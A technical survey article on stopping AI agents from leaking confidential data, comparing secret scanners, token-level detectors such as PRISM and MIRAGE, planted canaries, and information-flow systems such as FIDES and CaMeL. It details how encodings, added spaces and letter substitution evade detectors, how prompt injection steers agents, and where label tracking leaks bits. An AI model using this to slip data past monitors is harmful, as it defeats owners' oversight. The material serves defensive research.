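The strictest method compares exact hashes, the kind of fingerprint that ZTAC stores for files its agent has written. It almost never raises a false alarm, but it finds only exact copies. To catch excerpts, a scanner can hash short overlapping fragments instead. If it has stored a hash for every run of eight characters in salaries.csv, three pasted rows will produce many matches. An attacker who obtains these hashes can recover the short fragments by trying every combination, so the list needs protection too.

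Patterns describe the form that sensitive data takes. Many online services issue keys that start with fixed letters, so these keys are easy to recognise. Salaries are harder to recognise, because a pattern that finds them by matching a name followed by a five-digit number will also match part of many American addresses.

Randomness measures look for strings that no person would write. The usual measure is entropy:

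$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the string's characters equal to $i$. A random key of 40 letters and digits scores about 4.8 bits per character, the password "sunshine" scores 2.5, and the salary "52000" scores 1.4. A randomness check can therefore find a randomly generated key, but not a weak password or a payroll figure.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and can take the surrounding words into account. They work best on data that resembles those examples.

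A language model can also classify content. It can recognise "engineers earn about a fifth more than the sales team" as pay information even though the sentence contains no salary figures. But it is the slowest method, and text written by an attacker can mislead it.

The security firm Apiiro measured how often two popular scanners miss real secrets. When a Claude Code user approved a command and chose not to be asked again, the program could save the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub pages, and 1,122 of them contained at least one real secret. The scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, but both missed 215 (19%). The true share missed is probably higher, since Apiiro could count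 only the secrets it found.

Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, explains that the scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word.

For salaries.csv, the methods cope with the seven changes roughly as follows.

| What happens to the data | Hash of the whole file | Hashes of fragments | Pattern or classifier |
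|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renames, moves or links the file | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if it recognised the original |
| Someone copies the file | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if it recognised the original |
| Someone converts or excerpts it | Misses it | Finds unchanged fragments | May find it |
| A model summarises it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Someone encodes it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
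| A search index keeps pieces of it | Misses them | Finds unchanged fragments | May find them |

Content rules handle the first two rows well because they ignore a file's name and location.

### Where a scanner can run

A scanner can check text before it enters the agent's context, usually when a tool returns its result. Only a check at this point keeps a secret from the model. A scanner can also check data the agent sends out, for example in an email or a web request. By then the secret is already in the model's context, and the model may have reworded it.

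In either position, the scanner has to read the data, so it needs at least as much access as the agent. Its logs can also contain another copy of the secrets. If the scanner is a language model on another company's servers, that company receives the text before anyone has decided whether to share it.

Systems with several agents have another place to check, between one agent and the next. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, calculate why this matters. Suppose that a secret enters a context that several later agents share, and that agent $j$ repeats it with probability $p_j$. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of them repeats it is

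$$P = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

With three later agents and a 20% chance for each, this comes to 49%. The real figure may be higher, because each repetition gives the next agent another copy to read.

### How PRISM watches a model write

PRISM checks the text while the model is writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. When the model copies a key from its context, one token usually has nearly all the probability at each step, whereas in ordinary prose several tokens are often plausible.

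Tapwal and colleagues express this as a limit on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of at least $q$, and it has $V$ tokens to choose from, then

$$H \le h(q) + (1-q)\log(V-1)$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $q$. For $q = 0.9$ and 32,000 tokens, the formula limits the entropy to about 13% of its maximum (the paper prints 15.3%).

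Copying a secret reliably requires low entropy, but low entropy does not prove a leak, because a model is also certain of its next token when it copies a harmless quotation. In the training data, entropy averaged 9.4% of the maximum in outputs that leaked a secret and 18.3% in clean ones. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points in both groups, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

PRISM therefore combines entropy with other signals, such as whether the text looks like a credential. For each token it calculates a risk score between 0 and 1:

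$$r_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_t + b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_t$ contains 16 signals, $\mathbf{w}$ contains their weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. PRISM lets the token pass if the score is below 0.30, replaces it with a placeholder if the score is at least 0.30 but below 0.60, and stops the model if the score is 0.60 or higher. Training gave seven of the signals a weight of zero, so only the other nine affect the score.

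Tapwal and colleagues trained PRISM on 195 tasks from an invented healthcare company and tested it on 2,000 tasks from an invented payments company with different secrets. Four small open models worked in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor. The tasks ranged from ordinary requests to explicit attempts to extract credentials.

| Detector | Method | Tasks that leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
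| None | – | 71.2% |
| TruffleHog | Patterns and randomness | 64.2% |
| Language-model judge | A second model reads the output | 63.1% |
| detect-secrets | Mainly randomness | 43.3% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | Trained on labelled examples | 19.2% |
| Span tagger | Trained to mark sensitive words | 15.0% |
| PRISM | Scores each token during writing | 0.0% |

All the other detectors in the table checked the finished text.

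The result for the language-model judge is hard to trust because something probably went wrong in the setup. The judge's result matches that of a simple rule-based filter to the last digit, even when Tapwal and colleagues divide the tasks into three groups by how hard the prompt pushes for a secret. The judge also took an average of 31 minutes per task, whereas AgentBouncer's arbiter needs about three seconds per request.

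PRISM's reported side effects are also inconsistent. Tapwal and colleagues report no false alarms and say that PRISM left 89.3% of outputs unchanged. Yet 67.9% of the tasks, including about three in ten of the clean ones, reached the score at which PRISM stops the model. In a separate test on 200 tasks, about 14% of its alarms were false. The leak rate may well be right, but the claim that PRISM causes almost no lost work is doubtful.

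### Eight ways to disguise a secret

Tapwal and colleagues also disguised secrets in eight ways and measured how many each detector still found. All eight change the secret's form but a recipient could still recover the original.

| Kind of change | Versions tested | detect-secrets | TruffleHog | Language-model judge | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.6% | 67.6% | 36.9% | 100% |
| Spaces added | 2 | 4.1–5.4% | 4.1–5.4% | 4–68% | 95.9–97.3% |
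| Other characters added or swapped | 3 | 97.3% | 4.1–16.2% | 1–32% | 95.9–97.3% |
| Characters rewritten as codes | 2 | 89.2–91.9% | 4.1–6.8% | 10–82% | 100% |
| Letters substituted | 1 | 97.3% | 9.5% | 86% | 98.6% |

The detect-secrets results fit a tool that measures randomness. Replacing the letters of a random string with others leaves it random, but adding spaces probably breaks it into pieces too short to stand out. A document that prints a long key in short groups for readability can have the same effect, even without an attacker. ZTAC's outgoing scan similarly missed one encoded key and one split key.

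The judge detected secrets disguised by letter substitution more than twice as often as plain ones, perhaps because scrambled text looks suspicious. A company couldn't rely on this effect, because another disguise cut the judge's detection rate to 1%.

PRISM's lowest figure, 95.9%, is still high. It represents about three misses, since the percentages for PRISM and detect-secrets fit a sample of 74 secrets. PRISM's average risk score ranged only from 0.749 to 0.751 across the disguises. Tapwal and colleagues take this as evidence that copying a secret leaves the same trace however the model writes it down. But the score would also stay constant if they had altered the text after the model wrote it and reused the original probabilities, and their description doesn't rule this out. They didn't test chains of several encodings or attackers who adapt to PRISM.

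PRISM also needs the model's token probabilities, which many hosted services don't fully provide. In a 200-task test, a version that uses only the text allowed leaks in 1.4% of tasks, so most of the protection doesn't seem to depend on the probabilities. But Tapwal and colleagues give no results for that version on disguised secrets, where the probabilities should matter most.

### MIRAGE: detecting the act of encoding

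*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs inside a model that it is encoding something, rather than for the secret itself. It uses a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers the model calculates internally for each token. After training on eight kinds of encoding, the classifier recognised a ninth almost perfectly in most models.

In a test on 126 agent scenarios, 81 of them attacks and 45 harmless, MIRAGE achieved an AUC of 0.918. A randomly chosen attack therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless scenario about 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reading the hidden states while the model writes caught only 31 of the attacks, partly because an agent can have a program do the encoding. A second reading, taken just before the model starts to write, helps detect a plan to do this. With both readings, MIRAGE flagged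 69 of the 81 attacks.

Revankar and colleagues contrast the 0.918 with an AUC of 0.518 for a check that uses only the output. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the 0.518 comes from a different set of texts and from one weak method, which measures how surprising the text is. On those same texts, simply measuring the share of digits reached 0.874, and MIRAGE reached 0.969.

MIRAGE's false alarm rate depends heavily on the model. On harmless tasks about encoding, such as explaining how a code works, it flagged none with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and all of them with Phi-3.5. Extra calibration brought the Mistral figure below 5%, but Revankar and colleagues think Phi-3.5 needs retraining or a different kind of classifier. MIRAGE needs the model's hidden states, so customers of a hosted model can't install it, though the provider could.

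PRISM and MIRAGE act after the secret has entered the model's context. That is too late for someone like Roy, who wants to keep his solver code out of the context entirely.

### What small error rates do to 100,000 files

Suppose a company has 100,000 files, of which 1% are sensitive. Its scanner detects 98% of sensitive files and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
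| 1,000 sensitive files | 980 | 20 |
| 99,000 harmless files | 1,980 | 97,020 |

The scanner flags 2,960 files, and the share that are really sensitive is

$$\frac{980}{980 + 1{,}980} \approx 33\%$$

Two out of three blocked files are harmless, although both error rates are only 2%. An employee who reviews these mostly false alarms may start approving files without looking. Masking the suspicious lines does less damage than blocking the whole file, but the agent may still lose something it needs.

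The 1% share is realistic for some kinds of file. In Apiiro's search, 1.1% of the settings files contained a real secret. The 98% detection rate is more optimistic. If the scanner found only half of the sensitive files, as gitleaks did in Apiiro's sample, it would miss 500 of them instead of 20.

PRISM's tests don't show how many files it would wrongly block in such a company, because 71% of the test tasks leaked a secret and only 576 were clean. Even if PRISM really raised no false alarms on those 576, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean roughly 500 wrongly blocked files here.

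The 20 missed files will also tend to be the ones whose contents somebody has reformatted, encoded or hidden.

### Data hidden inside documents

A scanner and an agent can find different text in the same file. Suppose salaries.xlsx has a hidden column with everyone's pay. A scanner that reads only the visible cells finds a list of names, but the agent can read the hidden column with a Python script. Tracked changes cause the same problem in a text document, because a deleted sentence stays in the file until somebody accepts the deletion. Comments and metadata can also contain names or figures that don't appear on the page.

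Archives and images can also hide data from a scanner. Compression changes the bytes, so a scanner has to unpack an archive before it can recognise anything inside. This includes modern Word and Excel files, which are compressed archives. A scanner can't unpack a password-protected archive without the password, so it has to either block every such file or let it through unchecked. A screenshot of a salary table stores its text as pixels, so a scanner needs text recognition to read it, while many current models can read the image directly.

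Scanning the text that a tool returns avoids some of these mismatches, because the model receives that same text. If the agent's script prints the hidden column, the scanner checks it too. Scanning doesn't help when the script encodes the data before returning it and the model can decode it.

### Planted markers

An organisation can also plant an easily recognised marker in a document. Security teams have long used decoy files this way, and some send a network signal when opened. The signal fails if the thief is offline or a service removes the file's active content. A marker in the metadata or revision fields usually disappears when someone copies out the text.

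In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) put the marker in the text itself. They calculate a 16-byte identifier for each file from a secret key and the file's name, then hide it using character changes that a reader can't see. For decoys, they also have a small language model write the document so that its choice of words encodes the identifier. A filter between the user and the AI service blocks any request in which it finds one of these identifiers.

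The filter doesn't have to judge whether the text is sensitive, so false alarms are extremely unlikely. With ten million registered identifiers, the chance that a random value matches one of them is at most

$$10^7 \times 2^{-128} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-32}$$

Raz and colleagues found no false matches in 800 checks on unmarked documents. How often the filter recovered a real marker depended on how the text had been altered.

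| What happens to the text | Marked existing documents | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine cleaning by software | 100% | 99% |
| Cleaning aimed at hidden markers | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing by a model | 0% | 0% |

They also ran an AI-driven ransomware program on a simulated store of 288 files, two of which were candidates for marking. In both protected runs, the filter blocked the program when it sent a marked file to its language model, before it had encrypted anything. A program that uses a model on the attacker's own computer would bypass the filter.

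A company could put the same filter in front of its own agents to keep marked files out of their context. This would suit a long report better than salaries.csv. The identifier takes up a fair amount of text, and two of the three character methods put it at the start of the document, so three rows from the middle of a table wouldn't contain it. Replacing a letter in an employee's name with a lookalike would also stop a payroll program from matching that name.

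## Labels that follow data through the agent's reasoning: FIDES and CaMeL

A content rule usually misses a summary of salaries.csv, because a scanner finds none of the original text in it. Information-flow control attaches a label to data when the agent reads it, passes the label's restrictions on to anything made from that data, and checks those restrictions, rather than the text, before anything leaves the system. The sentence "engineers earn about a fifth more than the sales team" is then as restricted as the file it came from. Copilot's label inheritance does something similar for whole Office documents, but the systems below label individual values and messages while the agent works.

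### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind labels that follow data in 1976. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI agents, using two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, which matters because text from outside the company may contain an attacker's instructions.

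Suppose an agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$. The people who may read $z$ are those who may read both sources:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read $x$, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read $y$, only Ben and Carla may read a value $z$ computed from both. $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are. Combining data therefore never adds readers or raises trust.

The system runs this check just before a tool call that sends data out. If $D$ is the set of recipients, it allows the call only if $D \subseteq R(z)$. Another rule allows actions with consequences, such as paying a bill, only when trusted data alone led to the decision. This rule blocks a payment that the agent decided to make after reading a stranger's email.

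Declassification is an authorised decision by a company to release data despite its label's restrictions. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted.

### A message to all staff

Suppose the head of HR asks an agent to tell all staff when the office closes for the holidays. The agent reads the company handbook, which is public. It also opens salaries.csv, perhaps to get a list of employees.

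| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Everyone | Yes |
| salaries.csv | HR | Yes |
| Anything the agent writes after reading both | HR | Yes |

The agent drafts a message to all staff saying "The office closes on 24 December". Only HR may read the draft, so the system refuses to send it.

The sentence is harmless and its only fact comes from the handbook, but the system can't verify that. Both files were in the model's context when it wrote the sentence, and the output doesn't show which of them the model used. Letting the message through because it contains no pay figures would mean relying on a content rule again, and a model can convey a salary without writing a number, for instance through its choice of greeting.

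The refusal depends on the strict rule about readers. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy, which skips that rule when only trusted data influenced the decision to send. They reason that such a release is probably intentional. Both files in the example are trusted, so the looser policy would allow the message, even if it listed everyone's pay. This policy protects the company from attackers but not from the model's mistakes.

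### FIDES: keeping values out of the context

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that avoids many such refusals by not showing the model restricted data unless it needs it. Suppose the head of HR asks the agent to announce the holiday dates to all staff and to send salaries.csv to the payroll clerk, who works in HR. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

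1. **Labelling.** Code around each tool attaches a label to the result. It can label a whole file or each field separately, such as the sender and body of an email.
2. **Hiding.** FIDES compares the new label with the label of the context. The handbook is public and trusted, so the model sees its text. The label on salaries.csv is more restrictive, so FIDES stores the contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
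3. **Passing on.** The model writes the announcement, which carries no HR restriction. It then asks to send the variable to the payroll clerk. FIDES inserts the file's contents and their label just before the call.
4. **Checking.** FIDES checks both messages against the policy. Everyone may read the announcement, and the clerk may read the salaries, so it sends both.

Some tasks require the model to know what a variable contains. If the head of HR adds "but only if nobody's pay is missing", the model can't decide what to do from the variable's name alone. It can open the variable, which restricts its context to HR from then on, or it can pass the question to a separate, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

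The answer goes into a new variable, whose label also records the answer's form. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may let the main model read it and continue with fewer restrictions than it would face after reading a free-text answer, which is a limited form of declassification. The one-bit limit applies only to each answer separately. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possible salaries, yet their combined label is still yes-or-no, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label.

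Zhou and Zhang raise a different objection, that a short answer is safe only if its source has the authority to give it. For example, the answer to "has someone approved this draft for release?" is one bit, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the company.

FIDES also doesn't control what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent invites only employees below a certain salary to a meeting, the invitations contain no pay data but still reveal something about each person's pay. FIDES guarantees only that restricted data doesn't flow directly into an action. A stricter standard, noninterference, would rule out the invitations too. Costa and colleagues rejected it because, once the agent had read any confidential data, noninterference would forbid almost every action that outsiders could observe.

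### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 malicious goals that attackers plant as instructions in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o, 152 of the planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 succeed when its policy checks were off and none when they were on.

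The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Labels and checks alone halve the number of completed tasks, and hiding values recovers some of the loss. Many of the remaining failures are tasks the policy is meant to block. Several banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an attack would work. In the travel setting, hiding values helps little because the policy already permits most of the tools. GPT-4o also often misused the variables there. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the completion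 rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also hid only untrusted data in this test, not confidential data, and left out the fixed-form answers. The results are therefore good evidence about planted instructions, but they provide little evidence about how well hiding data would protect salaries.csv.

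Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on incomplete evidence, as happened in one successful task. A user asked the agent to change a password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking further, which broke no rule.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the data arrives

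CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from data more strictly. One model writes a complete program from the user's request and never receives the tools' output, so instructions hidden in a document can't change the program. A custom interpreter for a limited version of Python runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

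Suppose the head of HR asks for the cost of a 3% raise and wants the total sent to the finance director:

1. The planning model writes a program that opens salaries.csv, adds up the pay column, multiplies the sum by 0.03 and emails the result.
2. The interpreter opens the file and marks its values as coming from salaries.csv and readable by HR.
3. It does the arithmetic, and the total inherits both marks. The recipient's address comes from the user's request, so it is trusted.
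4. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the finance director may read the total. She isn't in HR, so it blocks the email unless somebody authorises the release.

If the pay figures were in a letter instead of a table, the program could use a quarantined model to extract them. That model has no tools, and the letter's restrictions also apply to its output.

CaMeL would handle the staff announcement better than an agent with one label for its whole context. If the program builds the message only from the handbook, the interpreter can determine that none of it came from salaries.csv. It can track the data because ordinary code, rather than a language model, combines the values.

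CaMeL is less flexible than FIDES. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the model open a variable and accept the resulting restrictions. CaMeL's planning model also has to be given the format of each tool's output, because it writes the code to process that output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that these formats had to be added to every tool description to get reasonable results. A fixed set of tools has to be described only once, but a folder of irregular spreadsheets would be harder to describe in advance.

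### Later tests of CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. The undefended agent completed 84%, a figure that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) also cites. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later reported a larger drop, with the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed falling by half when its policy checks were turned on.

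The security results have held up better. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested CaMeL with five models, using AgentDojo's original attacks and newly generated ones. Attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time with every model. Without an attack, CaMeL completed at most two-thirds of the tasks, and far fewer with some models.

AgentDojo may be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that require the agent to adapt more as it works. Every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer of these tasks than the undefended one, although most had completed over half of the tasks in AgentDojo.

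*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES and CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two versions completed similar numbers of tasks, but the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking:

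- **Steps that don't run.** A program may change a value only if some secret condition holds. When the condition fails, the value stays as it was, and an observer can learn something from that. CaMeL adds the secret's label only when the change happens, so the unchanged value looks public.
- **Retries.** When a program fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and nothing tracks or limits how many bits leak over repeated attempts.

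Labels protect data only within the part of the system that tracks them, though neither gap shows that the approach is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that CaMeL relies on an honest user and correct policies, and that several data flows, each permitted on its own, can together release information the company meant to protect.

### Why labels accumulate

CaMeL can track data precisely while ordinary code processes it, but when a language model reads several inputs together, nobody can yet reliably determine which of them its output depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that it depends on all of them. After enough reading, every piece of data carries every restriction, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another, which computer scientists call label explosion.

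Restrictions only tighten as the agent reads more data, so it can quickly lose the ability to write to anyone. After the agent reads salaries.csv, it may write only to HR. If it then reads a contract that only the legal team may see, and nobody belongs to both groups, it may not write to anyone. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that reading more data can never lift such a block.

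Labelling data in smaller units helps, since an agent that labels each email separately can avoid opening a restricted one. But the model receives its context as one stream of tokens, and there is no obvious rule for dividing that stream into units. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests practical ways to divide it, such as by message or by source website.

### NeuroTaint: finding the source afterwards

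Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to infer what an action depended on. Their system, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished run and looks for paths from risky sources, such as web pages, to sensitive actions, such as sending an email.

For each action, NeuroTaint first checks for a marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for a match with individual passages. If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had been replaced with neutral text. This test can catch a web page that changed the agent's decision without supplying any of the words. NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent stores in long-term memory, so it can connect a document from Monday to a report written on Thursday.

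Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 software frameworks for building agents. In half of the scenarios, data from the source reaches or influences the action. They scored each system by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall $r$ (the share of real flows found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2Pr}{P + r}$$

| System | Real flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 |
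|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The FIDES score is suspiciously low, since a program that flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.667. FIDES cautiously assumes that everything in the context matters, so it should raise too many alarms, but it missed nearly half of the flows. In four of the 20 frameworks, the FIDES version in this test flagged nothing, which suggests that it didn't recognise the tools there. Excluding those four raises its score only to 0.58, so they explain only part of the low score.

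Some of the gap reflects a real weakness in FIDES, which found only 5 of the 30 flows that crossed from one session or agent to another. According to Cai and colleagues, FIDES's labels disappear when a session ends unless they are saved with the stored data.

NeuroTaint's own score may also be too high, because Cai and colleagues designed TaintBench around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, although they fixed the correct answers before comparing the systems. They also mention a much stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies". If this means the scenarios with no real flow, the threshold would have suppressed false alarms in the very scenarios where they could occur. On two benchmarks by other researchers, the systems were almost tied, with 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on ToolEmu. Those benchmarks test whether an action was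 unsafe, not where its data came from.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the source. For the same reason, it could mistake a message about the handbook's pay policy for a leak from salaries.csv. It also missed 13 real flows, mostly where the agent had reworded the data several times.

NeuroTaint is meant for audits, where these errors are tolerable. It takes about a quarter of a second per run. Because it runs after the agent has acted, it could show the company that an email contained salary data but couldn't stop the email. Using it to decide which labels to drop would be riskier, because any flow it missed could then cause a leak.

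### Narrowing down what an answer used

A safer way to drop a label is to remove the labeled data and have the model answer again. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and others that estimates which inputs influenced an answer, then has the model write a new one from those inputs alone. For the holiday announcement, the system would drop salaries.csv and regenerate the message from the handbook. Even if the estimate was wrong, the new message can't contain salary figures, because the model no longer has them. The choice of which inputs to keep may still reveal a little about the ones removed.

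*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three further research directions. A label could record how much information the output carries about each source, not just name the source. Researchers could change or remove an input and measure how the agent's actions change, much as NeuroTaint's second test tries to do. They could also study the model's internal workings well enough to follow information through them. None of these yet gives the kind of guarantee that the cautious rule does.

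### Planning around the restrictions

An agent can also avoid restrictions by planning for them. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES into Prudentia, which gives the model the labels on its context and the policy requirements of each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must state why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterwards.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each job separately. The user can instead read the email and endorse it, so that one approval covers all ten jobs.

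Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of labels because the undefended agents in those tests acted without asking for approval, whereas real products usually request it for consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, finished without human approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
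|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels save work, because the system doesn't need to ask for approval when the policy already permits the action. The argument is persuasive for companies that would otherwise require approval. It is weaker for those that let their agents act freely, since every refusal is a new obstacle. The test also assumes that people reject harmful requests, although Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent approval prompts make users careless.

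APPA, a system by Kravchenko (of the software vendor Archestra) and colleagues, uses temporary copies of the conversation instead. The agent can start a copy, let it read restricted data, and get back one answer from a fixed list. When the copy ends, its restrictions end too, and the original conversation keeps its old label. An attacker's text could still make the copy choose a false answer, so the company using the agent has to decide separately whether to trust it.

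APPA checks both the context's current label and the label that a tool call would produce. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checked only the current label would allow the email, because it would register the ledger's label only after the call. In 1,320 protected test runs, no attack succeeded under the policies that Kravchenko and colleagues chose, and the agent completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks.

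### Who may release restricted data

The total cost of a 3% raise comes from salaries.csv, so it keeps the HR label even though the finance director needs it. Better tracking can't remove the label, because the total depends on the salaries, so somebody has to declassify it.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left general declassification out of Prudentia. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation, so they prefer to have a person approve each tool call. Removing the label from the total would also let the agent send the total to anyone.

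APPA takes the same approach but allows more kinds of approver. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can authorise one exact call, within limits the company has set. If the head of HR approves sending the total to the finance director, the approval covers only that message to that recipient, and the total keeps its label. ZTAC's single-use approvals work the same way for files. APPA can also use an approved program that removes the sensitive parts and gives the result a less restrictive label.

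*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web browsers that an agent controls. Its system, SOPGuard, labels data with the website it came from and asks the user before the agent enters it on a different site. On the researchers' own benchmark, this reduced unauthorised transfers to zero and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%. That result depends on the user answering correctly, and someone who regularly copies data between sites would get many of these questions.

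### Machine-checked guarantees

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to address the gaps in CaMeL. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and every operation passes it on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. This means that changing a secret input can't change the probability of any result that an outsider is allowed to see. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a program finishes, which can still reveal information about secret inputs.

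Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The proof covers the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, so there is no separate version where a programmer could have introduced a new mistake.

LLMbda also doesn't require a fixed division between a planning model and a quarantined one. A program can copy the conversation, let the model read salaries.csv in the copy, and then return to the original. If the program brings an answer back, the answer keeps the HR label. Endorsement is an explicit instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find every place where untrusted data becomes trusted.

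On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that another alternative, TACIT, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without separate planning and execution models. TACIT checks the agent's code with a type system before running it. In the only attack counted as successful against TACIT, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended a different one.

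A proof about the interpreter can't show that someone labeled salaries.csv correctly. It also covers only data that passes through the interpreter. If the agent starts a separate program, that program can read and write files without passing the labels along.

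## Tracking data across files and programs: Kairos and related monitors

A monitor in the operating system can track data through a separate program, because every program has to go through the kernel to read a file, write one or start another program. The monitor marks any program or file that the protected data may have reached, and it needs no support from the programs it watches. This tracking is imprecise. The monitor can detect that a script read salaries.csv and then wrote another file, but not whether the second file contains any salaries.

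### Four rules for passing on a mark

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a monitor of this kind for Linux. It uses eBPF, a feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Agent-Warden puts marks on files and on processes, which are running programs, and follows four rules:

1. A marked process passes its mark to every process it starts.
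2. A marked process marks every file it writes.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

All four have the same form. If $m_x$ is 1 for anything marked and 0 for anything else, and information may have passed from $u$ to $v$, then

$$m_v \leftarrow m_v \lor m_u$$

where $\lor$ means "or". These events can add a mark but never remove one. Agent-Warden applies the rules for reading and writing only after the operation succeeds, so a refused attempt to read a file marks nothing. It attaches a file's mark to the inode, so the mark stays when somebody renames the file.

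The fourth rule is deliberately cautious because a short script often returns its result to the agent through a pipe, a direct channel between two programs, and Agent-Warden doesn't monitor pipes. The rule covers this case by marking the parent, but it also marks parents that received nothing.

Agent-Warden places its first mark on the agent, so a mark means "connected to this agent". This helps an investigator who wants to know what the agent did. A monitor meant to protect salaries.csv would instead place the first mark on that file, and could then use the same four rules.

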